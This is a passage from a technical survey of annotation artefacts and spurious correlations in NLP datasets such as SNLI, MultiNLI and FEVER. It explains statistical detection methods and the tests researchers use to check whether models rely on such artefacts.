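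Suppose a shortcut has L = 100 and D = 0.3, and a better rule has L = 1,000 and D = 0.05. For n training examples, the shortcut has the lower total, L + nD, until n reaches 3,600. Beyond that, its extra errors add more to the total than the better rule's extra complexity does. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured pictures of handwritten digits, where colour was an unreliable clue to the label and shape a reliable one. Networks used colour when trained on small sets and shape when trained on larger ones. Across the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

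More data can reduce a model's reliance on an artefact without removing the artefact from the data, but it can also increase that reliance. Marty and colleagues added small watermarks to images that were complicated to learn but predicted the label better than shape did, and networks with enough data came to rely on the watermarks instead of shape. These were simple image tasks, so we can't infer from them how many sentences a language model would need to stop relying on a stock phrase.

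If a model relies on a feature because it is frequent and simple, making the feature harder to learn should help even if it stays in the data. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) tried this in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* with a spurious mark in images. Randomly moving only the mark, by up to two pixels in each pass through the data, substantially improved test performance. Replacing one stock phrase with several rarer ones might have a similar effect.

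### Links that carry meaning

The strict definition does not distinguish an annotator's habit from the meaning of a word. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers this a mistake and separates two properties. A word is informative if its presence helps to predict the label. The label is invariant to the word if replacing the word never changes the correct answer.

If the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict praise. "The pizza was amazing" is still praise if "pizza" is replaced with "movie", but not if "amazing" is replaced with "greasy". Other reviewers may dislike pizza, but they are much less likely to use "amazing" as a criticism. A model that relies on "pizza" is therefore more likely to fail on new data than one that relies on "amazing".

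Eisenstein also shows that words become informative about the label even when the annotation is faultless. In one-sentence reviews that consist of a dish, a verb with or without negation, and an adjective, the name of the dish is informative if reviewers prefer some dishes to others. Negation is informative if favourable reviews use it more or less often than unfavourable ones. Even if both use it equally often, the adjective is informative unless exactly half of the reviews contain negation.

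Suppose half of a set of reviews are favourable and half unfavourable, and a tenth of each kind use negation, as in "the pizza wasn't disappointing". A positive adjective then appears in 90% of the favourable reviews and 10% of the unfavourable ones, so a review containing one is favourable nine times out of ten. To remove this link, reviewers would have to express half their opinions by denying the opposite, which nobody does. Eisenstein concludes that almost every word in realistic text is informative about the label. Dataset builders should concentrate on informative words that could be changed without changing the label, and they need knowledge of the task to identify them.

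In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) propose two measures that make a similar distinction. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing a word with another that fits the context would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, and Joshi and colleagues call such features irrelevant. "Not" in a contradiction is usually necessary but not sufficient. A model should ignore the director's name, but it must use "not" together with the rest of the sentence.

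Their experiments suggest that balancing the labels works differently for irrelevant and necessary features. They divided MultiNLI pairs into groups with and without a feature, made the labels equally common within each group, trained RoBERTa on one group and tested it on the other. Accuracy was similar in both groups when the feature was a pair of exclamation marks, which is irrelevant. But when the feature was high word overlap between the premise and hypothesis, which is necessary, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, even though overlap did not predict the label in training.

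Joshi and colleagues think the reason is that the groups require different knowledge. For a high-overlap pair, the model may only need to know that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same thing, while for a low-overlap pair it may need to know that northern Canada is cold. They also erased each feature from the model's internal representation of the text. Erasing the exclamation marks did little harm, but erasing overlap greatly reduced accuracy on the pairs where overlap was misleading.

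The same word can have both kinds of link to a label. "Not" helps create a contradiction through its meaning, but SNLI's workers also used it more than they needed to. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that negation is correlated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions. This suggests that much of the correlation in SNLI comes from the workers, even though the word is often essential to the label.

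### Information that a reader needs

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) doubt that every spurious correlation can or should be removed. They begin with a training set of four reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are labelled favourable, while "very bad" and "not good" are unfavourable. Each word appears once with each label, so the set meets the strict standard. But a model can memorise the word pairs, and if it has learned that "very good" is praise, it will misread "not very good".

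If the pairs were balanced too, "very good" would have to be praise half the time and criticism the other half, and a model could learn nothing from the four reviews. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes everything there is to learn. This is a good argument against balancing without limit, but a weaker one against Gardner and colleagues, who ask only for single features to be balanced. Under that requirement, the four reviews still contain enough information for a model to learn what "not" does.

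The stronger objection is that balancing a dataset can stop a model from learning the default assumptions readers use when a text leaves something out. Someone who asks who the US president is, without giving a date, usually means the current one. People are normally happy to receive a gift, so readers assume this unless the text suggests otherwise. A model could not learn that assumption from a dataset with as many unhappy recipients as happy ones. Schwartz and Stanovsky would keep such correlations and add more examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor, so that the model also learns when the default doesn't apply. They make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between professions and gender, because using these as defaults causes harm.

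Defaults can also produce unjustified confidence. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The sentence doesn't show whether the writer was pleased, but the model labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of "great" and "surprise". They would prefer a model that can decline to answer or ask for more information.

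Much of the disagreement arises because datasets are used for different purposes. The strict standard suits a test of understanding, because a model that relies only on the usual meaning of each word should not score well on such a test. The standard suits training data less well, since a model has to learn from some data that "amazing" is normally praise.

### Which phrases to randomise

On the strict view, every word that is more common with one label is a candidate for randomisation, including "amazing", "for" and "to". A large dataset could have thousands of such words, and many of the most frequent have no synonyms.

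The distinctions drawn by Eisenstein and by Joshi and colleagues give a shorter list, containing only words that an editor can change without changing the label. The replacement need not be a synonym. In a film review, any other director's name can usually replace "Spielberg", which has no synonym. Necessary words require more care because only some replacements preserve the label. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Joshi and colleagues note that changing "the actor" to "an actor" preserves the entailment, whereas changing it to "the teacher" makes the hypothesis neutral. Similarly, a program could reword the negation in "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" and keep the label, but removing the negation would change the label.

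Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument implies leaving useful defaults alone and randomising only links that reflect a stereotype or the annotation process, such as the one between "cat" and contradiction. Under all these views, a program could swap "couch" for "sofa", since the choice doesn't affect whether one sentence contradicts another. Swapping "amazing" for "superb" doesn't change the label either, but it would not meet the strict standard, because "superb" is also praise.

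## How are artefacts found in a dataset?

Researchers look for artefacts in a dataset in two main ways. They can hide part of the input from a classifier and measure how well it still predicts the labels, which shows whether the visible part contains clues to the labels. They can also identify some of these clues by counting how often each word, phrase or other feature occurs with each label.

### Hiding part of the input

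A partial-input baseline is a classifier that receives only part of each example, such as the hypothesis without the premise. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out four steps for building one:

1. Decide which part of the input to keep.
2. Delete the rest from every training and test example.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
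4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test set.

The model has to be new because one trained on complete examples might fail on partial ones simply because they look unfamiliar.

Gururangan and colleagues ran their hypothesis-only test with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. MultiNLI has two test sets, a "matched" one with the same kinds of text as the training data and a "mismatched" one with different kinds.

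| Test set | Always choosing the most common label | fastText, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The two MultiNLI scores are close, so most of the clues must be phrasing habits that workers carried from one kind of text to another.

The score also depends on the classifier. On SNLI's hypotheses, Feng and colleagues reached 70.1% with BERT, while Román Jaimes, in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, reached 61.6% with the small language model ELECTRA-Small. A partial-input score is therefore a minimum estimate of how much the visible part reveals about the label, and it makes sense to try several classifiers and report the highest score.

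### Counting words

The simplest statistic is the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label, p(l | w). In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) counted the SNLI training examples with "nobody" in either sentence and found 2,368 contradictions and 13 examples with other labels. The share is 2,368 / 2,381, or 99.5%, compared with the 93% that Proebsting and Poliak found in a smaller portion of SNLI.

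Ranking words by this share alone doesn't work, because a word that occurs only once always has a share of 100%. Researchers have tried several measures that deal with this problem.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the share with the label's overall frequency:

PMI(w, l) = log [p(w, l) / (p(w) p(l))] = log [p(l | w) / p(l)].

A PMI of zero means the word and the label are unrelated. With natural logarithms and three equally common labels, "nobody" has a PMI of log(0.995 / 0.333) = 1.09. PMI ranks words in the same order as the share does, so a word that appears only once, in a contradiction, has a slightly higher PMI of log 3 = 1.10.

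Gururangan and colleagues corrected for this by adding 100 to every count of a word with a label. The share for "nobody" becomes (2,368 + 100) / (2,381 + 300), or 92%, and its PMI falls only to 1.02. For the word used once, the share becomes 101 / 301, or 34%, and the PMI drops almost to zero. Choosing a number other than 100 would change the ranking.

Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies PMI by the frequency with which the word and label occur together:

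LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log [p(l | w) / p(l)].

Here p(w, l) is count(w, l) / N, and N is the total number of occurrences of the words or phrases under study. LMI removes rare words from the top of the list, but it can put very common ones there instead. When Román Jaimes ranked SNLI's word pairs by their LMI with contradiction, "in the" came first. It occurs 33,127 times, only 42% of them in contradictions. "Nobody is", whose 1,784 occurrences are all in contradictions, came sixth.

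Román Jaimes therefore replaced p(w, l) with the logarithm of count(w, l), which grows much more slowly. This log-frequency LMI ranked "nobody is" first and brought "no one", "are no", "nobody has" and "is no" into the top 15. All of the new top 15 pairs had a share of at least 83%, whereas five of the old ones were below 50%.

The z-statistic measures how unlikely the observed share would be if the word had no link to the label. Gardner and colleagues calculate it as

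z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n),

where n is the number of occurrences, p̂ is the observed share and p₀ is the share expected without a link, which is one third for SNLI. For "nobody", the denominator is √(0.333 × 0.667 / 2,381) = 0.00966, so

z = (0.9945 − 0.3333) / 0.00966 = 68.4.

A single test at a significance level of 0.01 requires a z above 2.33. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so around 280 would pass by chance even if none were linked to the label. Gardner and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. This lowers the level for each word to 0.01 / 28,000, or about 0.0000004, and raises the required z to about 5, which "nobody" still far exceeds.

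An invented example shows how the measures differ. Suppose a common word occurs 30,000 times in SNLI, 40% of them in contradictions. Its z is (0.4 − 0.3333) / 0.00272 = 24.5, so the link between the word and the contradiction label is almost certainly real. But the link is weak, because a reader who always guessed contradiction on seeing the word would be wrong 60% of the time.

| Measure | "Nobody" (2,381 uses, 99.5%) | Invented word (30,000 uses, 40%) | Word used once (100%) |
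|---|---|---|---|
| PMI | 1.09 | 0.18 | 1.10 |
| PMI, 100 added to each count | 1.02 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| LMI × N | 2,589 | 2,188 | 1.1 |
| Log-frequency LMI | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0 |
| z-statistic | 68.4 | 24.5 | 1.4 |

PMI depends only on the strength of the link between a word and a label, whereas z also depends on the amount of evidence. A word that appears with one label 40% of the time reaches a z of 5 after about 1,250 uses, which is why Gardner and colleagues found many more suspicious words than a PMI ranking suggests. LMI gives "nobody" and the invented word similar scores, and the invented word would overtake "nobody" at about 35,500 uses.

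When choosing phrases to rewrite, requiring both a high z-statistic and a high share keeps words such as "in" and "the" from filling the list. Serrano and colleagues left such words out of their list of suspicious features because frequency alone tends to give them high z-statistics. The test also treats every use of a word as independent evidence, so when one worker has written a thousand hypotheses, that person's habit can look like a pattern in the whole dataset.

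No statistic can show whether a link is spurious. Gardner and colleagues also used their test to check whether a verb and preposition together predict what the prepositional phrase describes. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" describes the eating, while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" describes the spaghetti. Some pairs had a very high share of one label because of English grammar. After "have", a phrase starting with "of" almost always describes the noun, as in "have a cup of tea", and a model should learn this.

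### Refuted claims in FEVER

The same methods revealed artefacts in FEVER, a large fact-checking dataset. A model receives a claim and evidence from Wikipedia, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to settle it. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on the claims alone. It labelled 61.7% of claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and was 8 percentage points behind a leading system that used the evidence. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa scored 61.5% with the claims alone and 88.9% when it also received the evidence.

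Schuster and colleagues then ranked word pairs by their LMI with the "refuted" label. Most of the top ten were forms of negation, which they attribute to the way annotators altered claims to make them false.

| Phrase | Share refuted, training set | Share refuted, development set |
|---|---|---|
| did not | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 88% | 96% |
| only ever | 86% | 82% |
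| unable to | 88% | 95% |

Researchers check their models on the development set, a separate part of the data. All but one of these phrases are at least as strongly linked to "refuted" there as in the training set, so a model that learns them will score well on it. Most of the phrases don't contain "not", and a list of banned words that covered only the obvious negations would have missed them. "To be" is also in the top ten, although only 50% of its uses in the training set are in refuted claims, which is another case of LMI favouring a common phrase.

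Datasets whose claims come from other sources have fewer such clues. *FaVIQ* (2021) compared FEVER with its own dataset, whose claims come from questions people asked to find something out. All the top word pairs for refuted claims in FEVER contained negative expressions, whereas the top pairs in the new dataset were phrases like "of the" and "on september". *AmbiFC* (2021), whose claims also come from real questions, reports a claim-only accuracy of 62.2%, barely above the 60.5% from always choosing the most common label. These comparisons support the view that FEVER's clues come mainly from asking workers to alter claims.

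A claim-only classifier can also succeed by using knowledge from outside the dataset. If it has learned where an actor was born, it can judge a claim about the actor's birthplace without the evidence. Schuster and colleagues tested this with InferSent, an older sentence classifier, by giving it either random word representations or ones learned from a large collection of text. Accuracy was 54.1% with the random representations and 57.3% with the learned ones, so outside knowledge seems to have added only about 3 percentage points. It may have helped BERT more, since BERT was trained on Wikipedia itself.

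Schuster and colleagues also built a test set in which the claim alone reveals nothing. For each original pair of claim and evidence, they wrote a second pair with the same label but a contrary fact, and then combined each claim with both pieces of evidence. One original claim is about Aristotle:

| Claim | Evidence that Aristotle lived in Athens | Evidence that Aristotle never visited Athens |
|---|---|---|
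| "Aristotle spent time in Athens." | Supported | Refuted |
| "Aristotle did not visit Athens." | Refuted | Supported |

Every claim appears once with each label, so exactly 50% of the claims containing "did not", or any other phrase, have each label. The method turned 239 original pairs into 956. Two people checked a sample of 285 pairs and agreed with 94% of the labels.

Three models trained on FEVER scored 81% to 86% on its ordinary supported and refuted pairs, but only 56% to 59% on the symmetric set, where guessing gives 50%. A leading system had labelled the original pairs correctly, so unusually difficult originals can't explain the drop. But part of the drop may occur because much of the new evidence contradicts real facts, which could mislead a model that has learned those facts elsewhere.

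### Length, hedging and negation

Counts of individual words don't reveal that one kind of answer is longer or more cautious than another. Namjoo and colleagues looked for such differences with the six-feature classifier that guessed TruthfulQA's true answers. Its features were length, negations, hedges such as "probably", whether the answer began with a negation, average word length and the proportion of distinct words. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

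The researchers divided the data into five parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other four. They kept both answers to a question in the same part, so that the classifier was never trained on one answer and tested on the other. To find out what results chance alone would produce, they repeated the test thousands of times, randomly swapping the labels within pairs each time.

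The main measure was AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen true answer higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The classifier's AUC on TruthfulQA was 0.715. The word "nothing" occurred in 61 true answers and 0 false ones, and "no" occurred in 195 true answers and 49 false ones.

Some benchmarks were much worse. On HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can recognise invented answers, the classifier's AUC was 0.973. The invented answers, which a language model wrote, averaged 11.2 words, and the correct ones averaged 2.3. Without the features related to length, the AUC fell to 0.544. HaluBench copied 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, and on those examples the AUC was 0.971. On MedHallu, a medical benchmark of the same kind, the AUC was 0.821, and the invented and correct answers differed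 in more than length.

A low AUC only shows that these six features don't separate the labels. SNLI's hypotheses contain plenty of clues, but its AUC was 0.591 because none of the features captures words such as "outdoors" or "sleeping".

### Evidence and sources

Artefacts can also arise when researchers assemble examples from existing text. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, studied the "not enough information" label in fact-checking. Examples with this label pair a claim with evidence that doesn't settle it. An easy way to create them is to insert a fixed placeholder for missing evidence, or a passage about something else. A harder but more realistic way is to find a passage on the right subject that leaves the question open.

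Qiu and colleagues made several versions of SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, that differed only in this evidence. They measured its length and how many words it shared with the claim. The placeholders averaged 2 tokens. The unrelated passages averaged 182 tokens but shared only 1.3 words with the claim on average, compared with 6.2 for related passages that human checkers had confirmed as insufficient. A model could therefore learn to recognise short or off-topic evidence without judging whether it settles the claim.

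Qiu and colleagues trained three language models on the placeholder version, five times each. All 15 resulting models recognised every placeholder example, but none ever answered "not enough information" when the evidence was related to the claim. DeBERTa, one of the three, did slightly better when trained on unrelated passages, recognising 22% of 54 examples that people had checked. A claim-only baseline would not have revealed the problem, because the claims were the same in every version.

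Simple checks of length and overlap can reveal clues that remain after human checking. People had confirmed two groups of passages as insufficient evidence, but simple features were nearly enough to distinguish the groups. Passages from the same document as the real evidence averaged 24 tokens, while those from searches and cited papers averaged 217.

In *Fake and Real News*, a widely used collection of articles, the clues to an article's label come from its publisher. The real articles are all from Reuters, and the fake ones are from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) trained a classifier on only the subject field, such as "worldnews" or "left-news". It achieved a perfect F1 score because no subject appears in both classes. The tag "(Reuters)" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The dataset also contains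 duplicates, and in a random split, 19.4% of the test articles occur word for word in the training set.

Verma removed the subject field, the agency name "Reuters" and the duplicates, then trained a logistic regression on the remaining words and word pairs. F1 was 0.981, compared with 0.994 with the name and duplicates left in. Verma then deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights, along with every pair that contained them, and F1 fell only to 0.926. Reuters articles use "said" and name the day of the week, while the fake articles mention videos and image credits, but thousands of weaker clues remain without those words. To check the method, Verma shuffled the labels at random, and the AUC fell to 0.497, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

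These are spurious correlations between publisher and label, and workers' stock phrases did not cause them. They still matter for any attempt to remove artefacts by rewriting phrases, because if the clues are spread across a whole style of writing, replacing even a long list of expressions will leave most of the clues in place.

*Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (2026) describes similar tests on a benchmark for classifying parts of a conversation as harmful, productive or neutral. A classifier given only information about how each example was made, such as its source and template, had an average F1 of 0.995 across the labels. This is harmless if models never receive that information. More seriously, a classifier given only words and word pairs still scored above 0.92.

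### What these methods miss

A dataset can contain artefacts even when a partial-input baseline does no better than guessing, though this result is sometimes taken as proof that the dataset is clean. Feng and colleagues built versions of SNLI with obvious artefacts that such a baseline cannot detect.

In one version, they copied every hypothesis three times, once with each label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model can't beat guessing, since each hypothesis occurs equally often with all three labels. A model that sees both parts can read the answer from the premise. A premise-only baseline would expose this artefact, so Feng and colleagues made another version that defeats both baselines. They added a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and the combination determined the label:

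| Code word in the premise | With B in the hypothesis | With D | With F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs equally often with every label, so its PMI and z-statistic are zero, and neither sentence alone is enough to predict the label. A model that sees both sentences can still label every example correctly without understanding any of them.

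Such a dataset would not arise by accident, so Feng and colleagues also looked for clues of this kind in the real SNLI. They gave BERT the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, a net gain equal to 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of these examples, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". The hypothesis-only model predicted entailment, while the model that also saw "camera" correctly predicted contradiction. In similar training examples, the premise describes children smiling at a camera and the hypothesis describes them crying.

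Feng and colleagues count this as an artefact because a person would find the noun useless. That is a little too strict, since "camera" does suggest that someone may be posing and smiling. But a model that relies on this guess still isn't using the whole premise, and a hypothesis-only baseline can't detect that. Annotators who write entailments by deleting words from the premise leave another clue that depends on both sentences.

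A dataset can also look better in single-word counts even as its phrases become more predictive of the labels. Serrano and colleagues weighted the training examples differently so that thousands of individual words were more evenly balanced across the labels, but this strengthened the links between word pairs and labels.

It is easy to count phrases as well as words, and correcting for the extra tests raises the required z only from about 5 with 28,000 features to 5.6 with a million. A bigger problem is that longer phrases are rarer, so each one provides less evidence. Grammatical patterns are also difficult because someone has to think of them before a program can count them. An audit is most convincing when it combines baselines for each part of the input with counts of words and phrases and measures of length and overlap, but even then it can only rule out the clues it covers.

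Finding a clue also doesn't show that a trained model will use it. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) reports on synthetic data used to train language models by rewarding answers that a program can check. A classifier detected a real artefact in the data, but the researchers found no measurable difference in how far trained models relied on it. They recommend following a low-compute audit with an experiment that changes the suspected clue, where computing power allows, before trying to remove it.

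## How can one tell whether a trained model relies on an artefact?

A hypothesis-only classifier can show that a dataset contains artefacts, but not that a model with access to both sentences uses them. ELECTRA-Small labelled 61.6% of SNLI correctly from the hypotheses alone and 89.4% with both sentences. The model with both sentences may have labelled the same examples correctly by comparing premise and hypothesis, so these results don't support Román Jaimes's conclusion in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably comes from spurious correlations. Srikanth and Rudinger make the same point about a human learner, who would have to use the artefacts if the premises were missing but might do the task properly with complete examples.

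Researchers therefore have to test the full model. Weaker tests compare its accuracy on different groups of existing examples, while stronger tests edit the examples and measure how its answers change.

### Easy and hard examples

Gururangan and colleagues split examples into Easy and Hard based on fastText's guesses from the hypothesis alone, a method that needs no new examples. They tested three NLI models that used both the premise and the hypothesis.

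| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, Easy | MultiNLI matched, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

Gururangan and colleagues infer that the models rely heavily on artefacts. The gaps of 21 to 30 points fit that conclusion, although the Hard examples may also need more difficult reasoning. The Easy examples make up 67% of the SNLI test set and about 72% of DIIN's correct answers, a fairly small difference.

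The scores on the Hard examples are also evidence against complete reliance on artefacts. A model that used only fastText's clues would repeat fastText's mistakes and get every Hard example wrong. DIIN labelled 72.7% of SNLI's Hard examples correctly, so it must have used other information, probably including the premise.

### Single words

Gardner and colleagues used a single-word probe to measure a model's response to a suspicious word directly. For each word, they made one input with the word as the entire premise and an empty hypothesis, and another with an empty premise and the word as the entire hypothesis. They then averaged the probabilities that the model assigned to the label under study.

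For ALBERT, trained on SNLI, the words with the strongest statistical links to entailment raised the predicted probability of that label by 14.7 percentage points compared with the most weakly linked words. The increases were 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For RoBERTa, trained on the much smaller RTE dataset, the increase for entailment was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues suspect that dataset size explains the difference, but the models and the origins of the data also differed.

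The probe uses unnatural inputs because automatically replacing words in real sentences would have made most of them nonsensical. But ALBERT may favour contradiction when it receives only "nobody" and still use the premise when there is one. The probe therefore measures a model's default guess but not how easily other evidence can change that guess.

### Balancing the clues in the test set

If a model relies on a clue, its accuracy should fall on a test set where the clue no longer predicts the answer. Niven and Kao (2019) applied this idea in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. In the task they used, the model receives a claim and a reason, and chooses which of two statements, called warrants, connects them. In one problem, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that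 other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

BERT's best run reached 77%, only three points below the average for people without training in the task. Niven and Kao found this suspicious because the problems require knowledge about the world that the dataset doesn't supply. They looked for words that appeared in only one of the two warrants and calculated two figures for each:

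- Coverage is the share of all problems in which the word appears in only one warrant.
- Productivity is the share of those problems in which the warrant with the word is correct.

The word "not" had a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%, against a productivity of 50% for guessing. In the test set alone, its productivity was 52%, so "not" by itself can't explain BERT's score. Other clues included common words such as "is", "do" and "are", and phrases such as "will not".

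A version of BERT that saw only the warrants reached 71% in its best run, six points below the full model's best. Niven and Kao attribute this gap to clues in the reasons and claims, because the best warrant-only result rose by four points with the reason added and by two with the claim added. Adding these gains together is unconvincing because they come from the best runs of different models. On average, adding either part made the warrant-only model worse.

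Their new test set provides much better evidence. For every problem, they added a copy with the opposite claim, which makes the other warrant correct. For example, if the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each warrant is now correct once and wrong once, so neither "not" nor any other word in the warrants predicts the answer.

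BERT, trained on the original problems, scored 50% on average and 53% in its best run. A model that ignores the claim would choose the same warrant both times and score exactly 50%. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT learned nothing about understanding arguments, which seems fair for this dataset. But BERT had only 1,210 training problems, so the result may not apply to models with more data. Schuster and colleagues' symmetric version of FEVER works the same way, and models trained on the much larger original FEVER did slightly better than chance on it.

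A balanced test set can show that a model fails without the clues, but not which clues it was using.

### Changing the premise

Another approach is to keep the suspicious hypothesis and change the premise. The Counterfactual Attentiveness Test, from *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automates this by taking examples that a model has labelled as entailment or contradiction and replacing each premise with one from a random example. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so the label should become neutral. The score is the share of examples for which the model changes its answer.

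Models trained on RTE scored 97% to 100%, but those trained on MultiNLI scored 47% to 82%. A MultiNLI model often still labelled a hypothesis a contradiction after its premise was replaced with an unrelated sentence.

Partial-input accuracy predicted these results poorly. On SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset, a model given only part of the input reached 98.5% accuracy, yet models trained on complete examples changed their answers at least 97% of the time. Models trained on datasets with few detectable clues mostly used the full input, but so did some models trained on datasets with many clues.

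The test has two limits. It can't be used on SNLI, where only 70% of a sample of new pairs were neutral. Photo captions so often mention a man or a woman that two unrelated sentences can seem to describe the same person and contradict each other. A model can also pass by noticing that the sentences have few words in common. After training on randomly paired sentences labelled neutral, the language model T5-large improved from 71.5% to 99.7% on the test, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. It may have learned to use the premise, or only to recognise unrelated sentences.

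Srikanth and Rudinger's hand-edited premises avoid this problem because they stay close to the hypothesis. In one example, the hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise has a girl walking an ox through a green field, so the hypothesis contradicts it. In the edited premise, the ox is carrying her through the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis.

RoBERTa did poorly only on changes from neutral to entailment. It gave the new label in 90% of cases where a contradiction had become an entailment, and in 76% to 78% of cases for the other four types of change. Simple word matching can't explain these successes, because a fastText classifier given both sentences labelled only 16% of the edited pairs correctly. Srikanth and Rudinger also edited 300 examples from a dataset about whether new information strengthens or weakens a conclusion, and RoBERTa labelled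 about three-quarters of those correctly.

These results show that a model trained on biased data doesn't necessarily ignore the premise, though it may still rely partly on artefacts in the hypothesis. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 91% on ordinary SNLI pairs to about 73% on the edited ones, probably in part because the artefacts still pointed to the old labels. On both SNLI and MultiNLI, models seem to combine the premise with the artefacts.

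### Removing the suspected pattern

The most direct test is to remove one pattern from an example, keep the correct label, and measure how much the model's prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this process, from finding the patterns to reducing a model's reliance on them. It has four stages:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false, such as a check for "never" or "not" in the hypothesis. It suggested 625 patterns for MultiNLI.
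2. The program repairs faulty code, merges duplicates and tests whether each pattern is linked to a label. A link has to appear in one part of the data and again in another. The ten best patterns go forward.
3. The program looks at examples where the pattern is present but the label is not the one it usually accompanies. If the model still predicts the usual label too often, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern. The code checks that the pattern has gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label without being told what it should be. The program confirms reliance if the rewriting lowers the model's probability for the usual label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.
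4. The program uses the confirmed patterns to sort the training data into groups, which it can balance when retraining the model.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied this process to BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on MultiNLI. It confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same results in three training runs of each model. Half of the patterns appear below. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern, so a value of 1 means no link.

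| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change in BERT's probability | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words shared by premise and hypothesis | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 points | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise; "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 points | BERT only |
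| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise; "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last pattern as evidence that a strong link in the data doesn't guarantee that a model relies on it. But BERT's average drop of 7.4 points was similar to the drops for confirmed patterns, and they calculate that with only 27 usable rewrites, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. A larger sample might well have confirmed this pattern too. The pattern in the row above is better evidence, because with 78 rewrites, BERT's probability fell clearly while RoBERTa showed no detectable effect (p = 0.91). This suggests that two models trained on the same data can rely on different patterns.

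The effect sizes are less certain. GPT-4o removed several patterns at once when an example contained more than one, so each figure is an upper limit on the effect of that pattern alone. A human reviewer also judged that 5 of 50 accepted NLI rewrites no longer clearly fitted the label, for example because "never" had become "rarely". Even a perfect model should become less confident about such cases, which could account for part of a drop of 7 or 8 points.

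### Why a synonym doesn't count as removal

UNMASK's instructions to GPT-4o forbid removing a pattern by replacing the suspicious words with near-synonyms. They call this the "naive fix" and say it doesn't count as removal.

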